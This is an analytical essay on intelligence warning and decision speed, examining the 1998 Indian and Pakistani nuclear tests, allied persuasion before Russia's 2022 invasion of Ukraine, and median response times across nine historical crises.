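India exploded three nuclear devices under the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan, on 11 May 1998, and said it had exploded two more on 13 May. Pakistan responded with its own tests on 28 May. American agencies gave no warning of the Indian tests. They watched Pakistan prepare up to the last day, but this did not prevent its tests.

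The Pakistani case also comes close to isolating one of the four stages, choice. India announced its tests the day they took place, so Pakistan's leaders only had to decide how to respond. They did not have to work out what had happened, as American scientists did from fallout in 1949.

### The warning of 1995

India had tested once before, in May 1974, also without American warning. In late 1995 American satellites photographed what looked like preparations for a second test at Pokhran. Declassified papers edited by Burr (2013) show that the pictures were hard to read, and one message called the evidence "clear as mud". Analysts were watching cables that might carry measurements from a device in a shaft. On 13 December a thick cable seemed to have become two thinner ones. Two days later the cables looked different again, perhaps only because the satellite had photographed them from another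 angle.

The State Department protested without waiting for clearer pictures. The preparations had begun in November, and on 10 December the department told its embassy to arrange for the ambassador, Frank Wisner, to meet A.N. Varma, the principal secretary to Prime Minister Narasimha Rao. Wisner showed Varma a satellite photograph and warned him that a test would "backfire". President Bill Clinton telephoned Rao in mid-December. Rao said India would act "responsibly", and no test followed.

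Historians disagree about how much the warning had to do with India holding off on a test. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, writes that India pulled back because of American pressure. According to Burr, Rao had authorised preparations but was not going to authorise a test, partly because he was ambivalent about nuclear weapons. The State Department's intelligence bureau had come to a similar view by 24 January 1996. Its analyst wrote that it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare a test without authorising them to conduct one.

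If Burr is right, the warning of 1995 was a false alarm, because India would not have tested anyway. But the bureau also listed fear of international sanctions among Rao's reasons for holding back, and Wisner's visit must have made that fear more concrete. The protest probably strengthened Rao's existing reluctance. Robert Rochlin, a scientist at the US arms control agency, wrote on 11 December that if Rao had already decided to test, the United States did not have enough leverage to change his mind.

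### How India hid the next test

The protest showed Indian officials what American satellites could see, and therefore what to conceal. In 1995 the analysts had followed cables, trucks, crowds of workers and a mound of earth for filling the shaft. Burr writes that the Indians learned from 1995 and earlier episodes, and hid their work at Pokhran far better in 1998. *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise*, a news report from the day after the first tests, describes weeks of elaborate deception aimed at satellites and other forms of spying. "We had zero warning," an official close to the CIA said.

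Unlike the officials who guarded Magic in 1941, the State Department revealed part of what it knew in 1995 to make its protest credible. A New York Times article published two weeks after the 1998 tests, and cited in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, reported that the United States might have helped India hide them. The disclosure may have been worth it if the protest stopped a test in 1995, but the United States gained little from it if Rao was never going to test.

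India did not fully conceal its preparations. According to press reports summarised by The Independent, "clear-cut" evidence of them reached Washington at midnight on Sunday 10 May, but the analysts responsible were not on alert. It was then 9.30 on Monday morning in India, and Prime Minister Atal Behari Vajpayee announced the tests that afternoon. Reading the pictures at once would have given the United States a few extra hours at most. That would have been enough time for Clinton to telephone Vajpayee, but not for the weeks of pressure that the United States had applied in 1995.

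American officials had much more strategic warning. Vajpayee's Hindu nationalist party, the BJP, had promised in its election campaign to "induct" nuclear weapons into India's arsenal. He had authorised test preparations in 1996, when he was prime minister for less than two weeks. That August, as leader of the opposition, he asked Wisner, "What if we start underground tests?" The embassy concluded that he favoured a test. But on 13 April 1998, four weeks before the tests, a CIA paper on the new government suggested that no change in nuclear policy was imminent.

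Richelson suggests that India's retreat in 1995 helped convince analysts that it would hold back again. Specialists at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California also had a low opinion of India's technical ability. An arms control official reported in a 1996 e-mail that the specialists thought the pressure to test came from politicians, because Indian scientists knew how inadequate their capability was.

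### What Admiral Jeremiah found

On 12 May George Tenet, the director of the CIA, asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to review the failure. Jeremiah presented his findings three weeks later. His report is still secret, but he described it at a press conference on 2 June, and the CIA released his recommendations. They covered analysts' assumptions, how agencies set collection priorities, cooperation between agencies, and staffing and training.

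Jeremiah said that analysts had refused to believe the BJP would keep its promise to test. He found that policymakers had shared this mistaken assumption, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A Wake-up for the CIA*. The CIA had effectively no spies in India, and its overworked analysts could not keep up with the satellite data. "We did not get it right. Period," Tenet said in a press statement that day. He wrote in his memoir that Jeremiah's team had confirmed how hard the preparations were to identify, according to DNA's *CIA failed to detect Indian nuke tests in 1998*.

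The mistaken assumption probably made the other weaknesses worse. An agency with more pictures than it can read has to choose which to look at first, and one that does not expect a test has little reason to keep its India analysts on call over a weekend. Shakti Sinha, Vajpayee's private secretary in 1998, also blames American analysis more than American technology, according to The EurAsian Times' *How American CIA Failed To Detect India's Vajpayee-Era Nuclear Test Preparations*.

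Richelson calls the 1998 review strikingly similar to the internal review that followed India's 1974 test. The earlier review blamed the low priority the agencies had given India and poor communication among them. By January 1975, the recommendations included making sure that photographic interpreters read the images analysts had asked for.

### Seventeen days in Pakistan

The Indian tests surprised Pakistan too. *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Sublette, 2001) describes Pakistan's response in detail, with much of the account quoted from a Pakistani history by Azam (2000). The dates below mostly follow Azam.

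| Date in 1998 | Event | Days since India's first tests |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May | India tests | 0 |
| 13 May | Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif returns from abroad and consults | 2 |
| 15 May | Cabinet defence committee meets without deciding | 4 |
| 16 or 17 May | Smaller meeting probably decides to test | 5–6 |
| 18 May | Sharif gives the order | 7 |
| 19 May | Scientists fly to the test site | 8 |
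| 25–26 May | Soldiers seal the tunnel | 14–15 |
| 27 May | Engineers certify that the site is ready | 16 |
| 28 May | Pakistan tests | 17 |

On these dates, Sharif took 7 days to decide and the scientists took 10 to prepare.

The defence committee had to decide whether to test and which of two rival organisations should do it. The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission and the Khan Research Laboratories each said they could be ready within 10 days of an order. A.Q. Khan, who ran the laboratories, argued that his staff had earned the honour.

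According to Azam, only the finance minister, Sartaj Aziz, opposed a test. The country was in recession with low foreign currency reserves, and he expected sanctions. Sharif took neither side, and everyone else, including the heads of the armed services, spoke in favour. Dawn's *Sartaj opposed N-tests* (2009) reports that Naeem Salik, a retired brigadier who had worked on arms control for Pakistan's nuclear planning staff, remembered more than one dissenter, though he called Aziz the most prominent.

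The date of the meeting is also in dispute. *Remembering the nuclear tests*, a recollection from inside the Foreign Office published in The News, puts it on 13 May. Sharif met ministers and senior officers for several hours that day, so the two accounts may describe different meetings. In both accounts, the committee failed to agree. It is less certain that the decisive meeting on 16 or 17 May took place, since Pakistan has never acknowledged it. Azam infers that it did from the fact that neither Sharif nor the army chief could have ordered a test alone.

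The government spent part of the week assessing the likely consequences of a test. Sharif asked for a report on the likely effect of sanctions, and the Foreign Office tabulated other countries' reactions to India's tests every night. On 13 May Clinton announced economic and military sanctions on India, as American law required. G8 leaders, meeting in Birmingham that weekend, condemned the tests but did not agree on joint sanctions. Ministers who wanted to test could argue that the international response to India had been mild, while Aziz could answer that the same American measures would do more harm to Pakistan's much smaller economy.

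### What Washington offered

Strobe Talbott, the US deputy secretary of state, led a delegation to Islamabad. General Anthony Zinni, who went with him, said that Sharif's government at first refused to receive the delegation and that the army chief had to intervene (Dawn, *Sharif govt refused to receive US N-delegation*). The two sides met on 15 May, the day Azam says the committee met. Before seeing the delegation, Sharif told reporters, "We are in no haste to test the bomb" (Los Angeles Times, *Pakistan in 'No Haste' to Test Bomb, U.S. Told*, 1998).

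The Diplomat's *Behind the Scenes of US Nuclear Diplomacy With India* (2024) draws on Talbott's declassified papers. Talbott promised large amounts of financial and military aid and an invitation to Washington if Pakistan did not test. Sharif replied that he had not decided, but that pressure at home was "mounting by the hour". Benazir Bhutto, the opposition leader, was calling for an immediate test and Sharif's resignation.

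The details of the American offer were less generous. Officials discussed repealing the law that had cut off military aid, rescheduling loans and delivering 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had already paid for. Sublette writes that Pakistan seemed to want an explicit security guarantee, which the United States was unlikely to give. The Americans were mostly offering money and aircraft, but the Pakistanis who favoured a test worried about the balance of power with India.

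Clinton telephoned Sharif five times, first on 13 May. On 18 May he and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, spoke to Sharif together for half an hour. A third call followed on 22 May. The fourth, on the night of 27 May Washington time, lasted 25 minutes, and a White House spokesman called it "very intense". Pakistan tested within hours. Sharif told Clinton that India's threatening language had increased the pressure on him, according to a White House record of Clinton's 28 May call with the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin.

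### When did Sharif decide?

In Azam's account, which is the clearest, Sharif told Ishfaq Ahmed, the chairman of the atomic energy commission, on 17 May to prepare but wait for a final decision. On 18 May he summoned Ahmed again and said, "Dhamaka kar dein" ("Conduct the explosion").

Pakistan's foreign minister, Gohar Ayub Khan, told reporters about 17 May that the cabinet had already decided and only the timing was open. Sharif did not confirm this, and Clinton evidently believed Sharif. On 21 May, three days after the order, Clinton told Yeltsin that he was working to keep Pakistan from testing and had succeeded so far, according to the White House's *Telephone Conversation with Russian President Boris Yeltsin* (1998). If Azam's date is right, three of Clinton's five calls came after the order, and the joint call with Blair came on the same day as the order.

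It was still sensible for American officials to keep trying to dissuade Sharif. He could have cancelled the test until the last moment, and Rao had apparently let India's scientists prepare for one in 1995 without ever meaning to go ahead. The officials could see that Pakistan was getting ready, but they could not learn from satellite photographs whether Sharif had made up his mind.

Sublette doubts that Sharif had much choice, because he thinks the army would very probably have overthrown him if he had refused to test. In Salik's account, the politicians made the decision and the military leaders supported it. Both accounts may be right, since a prime minister can make the formal choice knowing that only one answer will keep him in office. In that case, the seven days reflect the time Sharif needed to gather support and hear the American offers more than the time he needed to decide.

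It is harder to tell whether fear of an Indian attack on its nuclear sites contributed to Pakistan's decision to test. Five hours after Sharif announced the tests, Pakistan told the Indian high commissioner that it had "credible information" of a raid planned for before dawn and threatened massive retaliation, according to Sublette, who cites Agence France-Presse. A report received after the tests cannot have caused them. But Pakistan had put its military installations on alert before dawn on 28 May, so its leaders may already have feared a raid when they went ahead.

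### Did the debate delay the test?

The split between 7 days of deciding and 10 of preparing is too neat, because work at the site began before the order. By the end of the week of India's first tests, American satellites had seen equipment arriving, and the CIA thought Pakistan might test as early as 17 May. The forecast was 11 days early, but the agencies kept watching. On 25 May officials said a test could come at any time. Late on 27 May they reported that Pakistan was pouring cement into the shaft and predicted a test within hours.

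Sublette finds it hard to believe that a country with no experience of nuclear testing could organise several explosions in 10 days. He suspects that planning began earlier, perhaps before India tested, and that Sharif may not have fully controlled the preparations. Some of the work was certainly much older. The tunnel already existed, and Pakistani scientists had been carrying out cold tests, which include every step except the nuclear explosion, since 1983.

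The army had told Sharif on about 13 May that it would be ready within a week to test at 24 hours' notice. On that estimate, Pakistan could have tested around 21 May, and waiting for Sharif's order delayed the test by up to a week. On the atomic energy commission's estimate of 10 days, given on 15 May, Pakistan could have tested on 25 May, and the delay was three days. If preparations began straight after India's first tests and needed 17 days, the debate may not have delayed the test at all.

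## How much time does persuading allies take?

In autumn 2021 American intelligence agencies concluded that Russia was preparing a large attack on Ukraine. President Joe Biden's government acted on the warning within weeks, but unlike Pakistan's leaders in 1998, who had to persuade only one another, it then spent months trying to convince its allies. Britain's official assessors were convinced by the end of the year. French military intelligence remained unconvinced until the evening before the invasion, and Ukraine's own leaders doubted the warning until Russian forces crossed the border on 24 February 2022.

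| Date | Event | Days before the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2021 | US military raises an alert over Russian drills | 330 |
| October 2021 | US agencies judge a major attack likely | 116–146 |
| Early November | CIA director warns Moscow | About 110 |
| November | US intelligence chief briefs NATO members | 86–115 |
| 1 December | France and Germany let NATO start its crisis system | 85 |
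| Early December | US officials give the press details of the invasion plan | About 80 |
| 20 January 2022 | Biden says publicly that he expects an invasion | 35 |
| 17 February | US secretary of state describes the coming attack | 7 |
| 23 February | Allied intelligence persuades French analysts | 1 |
| 24 February | Russia invades, and sanctions follow within hours | 0 |

The March alert could count as the first signal. Russia soon sent those troops back to base but left their heavy weapons near Ukraine, according to *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* by Hinnant, Chernov and colleagues (2022). The Intercept (2022) reported that American agencies realised this would speed up a later mobilisation but could not tell what President Vladimir Putin intended. An official says in the BBC's *Ukraine* that, from the summer, Western intelligence could see a small group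 of senior Russians planning to invade the whole country.

October 2021 is a better date for when American leaders understood the danger. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) describes high-level White House meetings that month about a likely "significant strategic attack". John Sullivan, then the American ambassador in Moscow, also dates the realisation to October, according to Harvard Gazette's *Imagining a different Russia* (2024).

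Biden did not need allies' agreement for his first step, which was to send William Burns, the CIA's director, to tell the Kremlin that Washington knew about its preparations. The White House publicised the trip. Soon afterwards American officials began sharing more intelligence and discussing sanctions with allies. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, recalled Biden telling her that allies had to see an invasion as "a plausible possibility" so that joint planning could start. This was much easier than convincing them that Russia would invade.

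### Why Britain largely agreed

Britain had helped to gather the evidence, so British analysts did not have to take an American conclusion on trust. Officials described the work to the BBC as a joint American and British effort. GCHQ, which intercepts communications, and MI6, the foreign intelligence service, both contributed.

Some people in London still reacted with near-disbelief. Late in the year the Joint Intelligence Committee, which produces Britain's agreed intelligence assessments, judged an invasion "highly likely", and the wider government began to accept the warning only then. The committee followed strict procedures adopted after Britain's mistakes over Iraq. Even the ally with the best access to the evidence therefore needed roughly two to three months from the American assessment in October.

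British officials were also worried because Russian units sent to Belarus for a large exercise had stayed there with big stocks of ammunition. Estonia's foreign intelligence service judged that Russian forces would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February and would then need only a political decision. The service was forecasting readiness, which Grabo thought analysts could judge better than the date of an attack.

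### Why France and Germany doubted

French and German officials could see the troops too. In mid-November a senior European diplomat told the Associated Press that their government saw the build-up but saw no intention behind it.

The Iraq war made the American case harder to believe. In 2002 and 2003 the United States and Britain had justified invading Iraq with claims about weapons of mass destruction that inspectors never found. Huminski (2023), in *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence*, argues that this memory fed French and German scepticism. Washington added to the scepticism by withholding raw intercepts and reports from many European allies. It had good reason to protect its sources, but withholding the material meant asking governments that distrusted American judgement to rely on it.

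The French also read Russian interests differently. General Thierry Burkhard, head of the French armed forces, said French intelligence had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a "monstrous cost" and thought Russia had other options. They were right about the cost. By August 2023 American officials privately put Russian casualties at 300,000, including 120,000 dead. Gustafson and colleagues fault the French analysts for assuming that Putin would weigh such losses as they did, much as Zeira had assumed that Sadat would not start a war he could not win. According to reports of American intercepts, some Russian officials who were not making the decision also worried that Putin underestimated the cost of an invasion.

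German and American assessments were closer than they later appeared. In late January 2022 Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said Russia was prepared to attack but had not decided to. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said much the same in December, and most American officials still held that view in January. German and American officials disagreed more about how likely Putin was to invade. Shortly before the invasion, Kahl reportedly told CIA director William Burns that it was not going to happen, and Kahl was in Ukraine for talks when it began.

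Kahl later pointed out that the Americans and British had been wrong about the timing before. American officials had thought an attack likely on 20 January, and Biden had told allies it could come on 16 February. When nothing happened on the second date, a Russian ambassador joked that European wars rarely start on a Wednesday. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* says critics were already comparing the warnings to the story of the boy who cried wolf. The second date was only eight days too early, but each time a date passed without an attack, the warnings became easier to dismiss, as Oster's had in 1940.

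### What alarm would cost Ukraine

President Volodymyr Zelensky had the most to lose from both an invasion and public alarm about one. In January he asked Biden to "calm down the messaging" because talk of war was panicking the markets. Estimates put the economic cost at more than $15 billion. Zelensky later said that if the government had spread chaos beforehand, people would have fled and the Russians would have "devoured" those who remained. Harper's *Operation Overshare* (2022) describes his repeated complaints that Western officials were in effect doing Putin's work for him.

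France could prepare for an invasion at little cost, but Ukraine would have had to pay for full mobilisation immediately and might have driven away the people and money it needed for its defence. This helps explain why Zelensky set a higher standard of proof. But he also doubted the forecast itself. He and his closest advisers did not think a full invasion would be rational, and according to Ukrainian assessments, the main attack would come in the Donbas, the eastern region where fighting had continued since 2014.

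These doubts had military consequences. General Valery Zaluzhny, the commander-in-chief, wanted to mobilise faster, but political objections held him back. Ukrainian planners thought that the Russian forces north of Kyiv were a diversion and that the ground there was bad for an offensive. When the attack came, Russia outnumbered the defenders in the north by 12 to 1. The Ukrainian government had made some preparations, but the US government could not mobilise Ukraine's army on its behalf.

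### What publishing the intelligence could prove

From early December, American officials released intelligence on a scale the BBC's sources considered unprecedented. They told reporters that Russia had at least 70,000 troops near the border and was planning an offensive with up to 175,000. Specialists worked day and night to decide what they could safely declassify. In January, Britain named people whom Moscow allegedly wanted to install as a puppet government in Kyiv, and the United States later described plans to fake a Ukrainian atrocity as a pretext for war. On 17 February, Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, set out the sequence he expected, from a staged provocation to an attack on Kyiv, and events largely followed it.

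Huminski writes that the campaign's main aim was to convince allies and that deterring Putin came second. Commercial satellite pictures helped because anyone could use them to check the troop movements. But French military intelligence already had what its later chief called a clear understanding of the build-up. The dispute was about Putin's intentions, and the most persuasive evidence of those was too sensitive to publish in full.

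The releases weakened Russia's excuses for war and may have stopped it from staging some of the provocations. They may also have exposed sources. In *Foreign Affairs*, a former CIA officer warned that adversaries adapt when a government keeps revealing what it knows. India had adapted in this way by 1998. The releases did not stop the invasion, and Huminski doubts that anything short of Ukraine's capitulation would have.

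### Three kinds of consultation

Officials use "consulting allies" for three different activities, which take different amounts of time:

- Checking evidence: asking another government whether it reads the intelligence the same way, or has better information.
- Obtaining consent: getting permission from a government that can block a step.
- Coordinating action: arranging what each government will do, and when.

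Checking evidence took up most of the time before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Persuading French analysts took about three months, from Haines's November briefing to 23 February, when intelligence from NATO allies convinced them. In 1949, British officials agreed overnight to help collect radioactive samples. The French took longer because they had to change their minds about Putin, while the British only had to send up aircraft.

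The need for allies' consent delayed fewer steps. France and Germany objected to starting NATO's crisis management system but dropped their objections on 1 December, within weeks of the American briefings. The system only identifies whether there is a crisis and starts preliminary planning, so the Associated Press called the step essentially symbolic. Germany's refusal to let Ukraine obtain military equipment through NATO was more serious, but it did not stop other governments from sending weapons themselves. British intelligence strengthened the argument within the British government for supplying NLAWs, the shoulder-fired anti-tank missiles that proved important in the war's first weeks.

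Allied consent would have mattered more for sanctions. Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020), in *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, explain that an American president who takes a warning seriously can act quickly. Most European governments are coalitions, and the European Union often needs its members' unanimous agreement to act decisively, so one reluctant member can hold up the rest.

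Allied governments began coordinating in November and continued while they argued over the evidence. They could plan sanctions without agreeing that Russia would invade, because they would bear the cost of those sanctions only if it did. A minister who thought the chance of an invasion was 10 per cent could still agree on a response.

### Did consultation slow the response?

The sanctions are good evidence that persuading allies need not delay a response. The United States and European governments announced them within hours of Russia's attack on 24 February. If talks had begun that day, the EU would have been seeking agreement while Russian troops advanced on Kyiv. Because the talks began in November, the governments did that work while they were waiting anyway. Kennedy avoided such delay in 1962 by telling allies what he had already decided, but Biden needed European governments to impose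 sanctions of their own.

Intelligence officials told the BBC that sharing their findings had made the Western response faster and more united. They had an interest in saying so, but Huminski also concludes that early sharing laid the foundation for a faster response, though he admits that nobody can prove what would otherwise have happened. The invasion itself probably accounts for some of the speed. After Iraq attacked Kuwait, Saudi Arabia agreed within four days to accept American troops, without months of talks beforehand.

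Washington also prepared on its own while its allies argued. Nakashima and Parker reported in The Washington Post before the invasion that a White House "Tiger Team" had held two long exercises, one with cabinet members. The team wrote a playbook of responses for the first day of an invasion and the two weeks after it. In *War in Ukraine*, a review of recent books on the war, Hoffman (2025) adds that White House staff proposed the team after poor planning for the withdrawal from Kabul that summer. Hoffman also describes a chapter by Alexander Bick, a former insider, who credits the team with developing ideas that agencies would otherwise have neglected but admits that it failed to imagine some possibilities.

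Ukraine received less help than it wanted. On 25 February Zelensky pleaded for stronger sanctions, foreign troops and a no-fly zone. Other governments did not send troops or impose a no-fly zone, and there is no sign that more time for consultation would have changed this. Some critics argue that Western governments could have sent more weapons, and sent them sooner. One reason they did not may be that the American and British analysts who correctly forecast the invasion also expected Russia to win quickly. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* calls expert judgements of the two armies "wildly at variance with reality". An ally that accepted the whole American assessment might have concluded that heavy weapons would arrive too late to help.

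After the invasion, allies sometimes made Washington act sooner. Hoffman also reports criticism from Kori Schake of the American Enterprise Institute, who argues that the Biden administration refused to send some of the advanced weapons Ukraine requested until other countries stepped in or public pressure became too strong. She attributes the hesitation to the administration's own aversion to risk.

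Sharing a plan with allies early is risky when the plan depends on surprise. Sullivan's staff had a plan to freeze about $300 billion that Russia's central bank held abroad, and hoped the shock might halt the war. They told only a small group because they feared that Russian intelligence would discover the plan, according to The Japan Times (2023). Russia could have moved some of the money if it had found out. Two days after the invasion, Sullivan's staff were still waiting for Biden to join a call on how to stop the war.

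## How long does each stage usually take?

Biden took his first step on Ukraine about three weeks after American agencies judged a major attack likely, a fairly typical delay for the nine crises described so far. In seven of them, leaders made a decision with a known date, 7 to 222 days after the first signal. The table gives the days since the first signal in brackets.

| Crisis and response | First signal | Leaders informed | Decision taken | Action in effect |
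|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor: defend Hawaii | 24 September 1941 | Not before the attack | None | None |
| Soviet atomic test: hydrogen bomb | 3 September 1949 | 9 September (6) | 31 January 1950 (150) | Not before 1951 |
| Cuba: naval quarantine | 7 September 1962 | 16 October (39) | About 20 October (43) | 24 October (47) |
| Egypt and Syria: call-up of Israeli reserves | 25 September 1973 | 25 September (0) | 6 October (11) | About 8 October (13) |
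| Soviet alert: reassure Moscow | 2 November 1983 | 19 June 1984 (230) | No known date | No known date |
| Kuwait: send forces to Saudi Arabia | 17 July 1990 | By 24 July (7) | 5 August (19) | 8 August (22) |
| Indian tests: Pakistani test | 11 May 1998 | 11 May (0) | 18 May (7) | 28 May (17) |
| Al-Qaeda: new strategy | 25 January 2001 | 25 January (0) | 4 September (222) | Not before the attacks |
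| Ukraine: first step, then sanctions | October 2021 | October 2021 | Early November (about 22) | 24 February 2022 (116–146) |

Some entries are judgement calls. The Pearl Harbor row concerns an attack on Hawaii specifically, because Washington already expected war somewhere by 27 November. In 1990 the United States sent refuelling aircraft to the Gulf on 24 July, so someone with authority must have taken the warning seriously by then. For Ukraine, the decision is Biden's choice to send Burns to Moscow, and the 22-day figure assumes the first signal came in mid-October.

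The median time from warning to decision is about three weeks for seven of the nine crises. Leaving out the other two, Pearl Harbor and the Soviet alert, makes governments look faster than they were. Japan attacked 74 days after the first signal, before anyone had decided to defend Hawaii against an air raid, and Reagan did not receive Casey's memorandum for 230 days. If both count as slower than Kennedy's 43 days, the median for all nine is 43 days.

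### Estimates for each stage

| Stage | Times counted | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation: from the first signal until officials accept the threat as real | 11 days (1973), 15 (1990), 16 (1949), 38 (1962) | 15–16 days |
| Dissemination: from an agency's receipt of a report until a leader or commander has it | Hours (1973), about 15 hours (1941), overnight (1962), 2 days (1949), 3 days (1983) | Under a day |
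| Allied consultation | Overnight (Britain, 1949), 1 day (Latin America, 1962), 4 days (Saudi Arabia, 1990), 2–3 months (Britain, 2021), about 3 months (France, 2021–22) | 4 days |
| Choice: from leaders informed to decision | 4 days (1962), 7 (1998), 11 (1973), 12 (1990), about 22 (2021), 144 (1949), 222 (2001) | 12 days |

Adding these medians would count some days twice. In 1973, Meir heard Hussein's warning on the first evening, so the next 11 days count toward both the confirmation and choice stages.

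The median dissemination time covers only reports that arrived. Most important reports either reached a leader within three days or did not reach one in time. The translated Japanese request for a plot of ships in Pearl Harbor was in Washington for 59 days before the attack. The CIA's cable about Hazmi went unused for about 17 months.

The four-day median for consulting allies is a poor guide to any particular case, because allies who had to provide a service or give permission did so within days, while persuading allies that an invasion was likely took months. Chiba (2019) studied 255 crises between states since the Second World War and estimated that a military coalition makes a crisis last about 284 days longer. The estimate covers the whole crisis, so it does not show that coalitions decide more slowly.

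### Starting the clock elsewhere

The totals depend heavily on which event counts as the first signal. The next table changes only the starting date and keeps each decision date the same.

| Decision | Earliest start | Start used above | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan's test | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Forces for Saudi Arabia | 19 days | 19 days | 3 days, from the invasion |
| Quarantine of Cuba | 71 days, from McCone's first suspicion | 43 days | 4 days, from Kennedy's briefing |
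| Israeli call-up | Over 5 months, from Hussein's spring warning | 11 days | Over 4 hours, from the call that woke Meir |
| First step on Ukraine | About 220 days, from the March alert | About 22 days | About 22 days |
| Hydrogen bomb | About 3 years, from the report on the Bitterfeld factory | 150 days | 130 days, from Truman's announcement |
| Al-Qaeda strategy | About 6 years, from the 1995 estimate | 222 days | 29 days, from Bush's August briefing |
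| Median | Over 5 months | About 22 days | 7 days |

The median for the same seven decisions is therefore either one week or more than five months, depending on the starting date used. The earliest dates rely most on hindsight, and the latest leave out most of the intelligence work. Only Pakistan's figure stays the same, because India announced its tests immediately.

### The International Crisis Behavior project

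A much larger set of cases comes from the International Crisis Behavior project, an academic effort to record every crisis between states since the First World War. Its *Version 16* covers 512 crises from 1918 to 2021 and has 1,131 entries for "crisis actors", each of which describes one state's part in one crisis.

The codebook by Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2003), *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001*, defines the trigger as the act, event or change that leads decision-makers to simultaneously perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a heightened probability of fighting. Researchers date the trigger using evidence of what leaders thought, such as diaries, memoirs and speeches. The major response is the action that best captures the main thrust of a state's behaviour, such as the quarantine of Cuba. Researchers date it to the day leaders decided on it or, if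 that is unknown, the day they carried it out. The day of the trigger counts as day 1.

This clock starts later than an intelligence clock because it starts only when leaders feel they are in a crisis. Collection, analysis and dissemination have usually finished by then. Even when an intelligence report triggers the crisis, as reports of a Soviet submarine base at Cienfuegos in Cuba did for the United States on 16 September 1970, the count excludes any time the report spent being translated or waiting to be read.

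The two methods give very different results for the Cuban missile crisis. The intelligence clock starts with the agent's letter of 7 September, 43 days before Kennedy's decision on 20 October. Under the project's rules, the crisis would begin on 16 October, when Kennedy learned of the missiles, and his decision would fall on day 5. For Pakistan in 1998, the two methods agree, except that the project counts the first day as day 1.

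The project publishes every state's response time in a data file, but its Version 16 page gives no median or distribution, so anyone who wants a base rate has to calculate it. The times are probably skewed, since none can be shorter than one day while a few may run to months, so a median would describe the typical case better than an average. The right comparison for that median is the 12 days for choice, or the 7 days in the last column above, because the project does not time the earlier stages.

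Even the later starting point is partly a matter of opinion. In *Introducing ICBe*, Douglass, Scherer and colleagues (2022) turned the project's written histories into a detailed record of events and concluded that the start and end dates of crises are arbitrary. Accounts of a crisis keep going back to earlier events to explain it. For the Cuban missile crisis, they searched 2,020 documents and found 51 details that at least five of them mentioned, but the project's own history included only 17 of these.

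### What makes a decision faster?

Five conditions could plausibly speed up a decision: an event nobody can deny, a visible deadline, an available plan, agreement among advisers, and little harm if the action turns out to be wrong.

Governments usually decided quickly after an undeniable event. Bush had a policy three days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, but had gone 16 days without one while the troops gathered. Kennedy took four days to decide after seeing proof of the missiles in Cuba, Sharif took seven after India's nuclear tests, and Western governments announced sanctions within hours of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The exception was Truman, who decided on the hydrogen bomb 130 days after announcing the Soviet atomic test. But the undeniable event is often the harm itself, as in 1990 and 2022, when governments decided quickly but too late to prevent the invasions.

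Decisions also tended to be faster when there was a visible deadline, as with the drifting debris in 1949 and the unfinished missile sites in 1962. The two slowest decisions, on the hydrogen bomb and al-Qaeda, had no deadline. This pattern is partly automatic, however, because any decision made before a near deadline must have been quick. When leaders miss the deadline, the table lists either no decision or a late one forced by the attack.

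The best evidence on how plans affect the speed of decisions comes from 1949. After announcing the Soviet atomic test, Truman took 26 days to approve more atomic bomb production, for which officials had a plan, and 130 days to decide on the hydrogen bomb, for which they had none. Both decisions involved the same president and threat, but the production plan was also much less controversial. Having a plan did not make leaders believe a warning, however. Israel knew how to mobilise its reserves but waited 11 days, and Schwarzkopf's plan for defending Saudi Arabia was not used until Iraq had taken Kuwait.

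Agreement among advisers is a weak predictor of how quickly a government decides. Kennedy's advisers were deeply divided but settled the matter in four days, while Sharif took seven even though his were nearly unanimous. Bush's principals approved the al-Qaeda strategy with little discussion once they met, but it took 222 days to convene them. In these cases, speed depended more on how soon the question reached someone who could settle it.

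Within a single crisis, leaders had the same evidence for each step, and the harm a mistaken step would do explains why they took some steps sooner than others. In 1973 Dayan soon sent one more brigade to the Golan Heights, but the more expensive call-up did not come until the last morning. In 2021 Biden sent an envoy to Moscow within weeks, while Zelensky put off a far more expensive mobilisation. The act-or-wait rule would predict this pattern. The summer of 2001 is a counterexample. Officials failed to take even cheap precautions at home, mostly because nobody thought it was their job.

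Leaders' personalities may matter too. *Crisis Leadership in the Time of COVID* (2025) reports that leaders who were open to information responded significantly faster to the pandemic. Leaders with a strong need for power or with more complex ways of thinking tended to be slower, but that effect faded as governments copied one another.

Seven decisions are too few to separate this many influences, especially when anyone judging whether a deadline was "visible" already knows the outcome. The International Crisis Behavior data could be used to test some of these influences on far more cases. The data include the kind of trigger (from a verbal threat to a full-scale attack), the gravity of the threat and the number of people who made the decision. But none of the 80 variables in the 2003 codebook records whether a plan existed or how damaging a mistaken response would have been.

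### Which crises are missing?

The medians above rest on very few cases. If any one of the seven decisions is removed, the median time from warning to decision falls somewhere between 20 and 33 days. The responses also differ greatly in size, since sending an envoy to Moscow and building a hydrogen bomb each count as one decision. The Global Observatory criticised *Time to react* (2014), a book on how quickly international organisations respond to conflicts, for a similar problem, since a large peacekeeping force is harder to approve than a handful of civilian advisers. *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* (2025) partly addresses this by timing recognition, decision and implementation separately and taking account of how precise and binding the measures are.

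Seven of the nine crises concern American leaders, but this may distort the results less than expected. *International Crisis Decisionmaking as a Two-Level Process* examined 895 entries in the project's data and found that democracies and other states behave similarly early in a crisis, when both are reacting to the trigger. However, the study compared what states did, not how fast they acted. American agencies also have unusually good satellites and a large number of committees, which could make the times shorter or longer.

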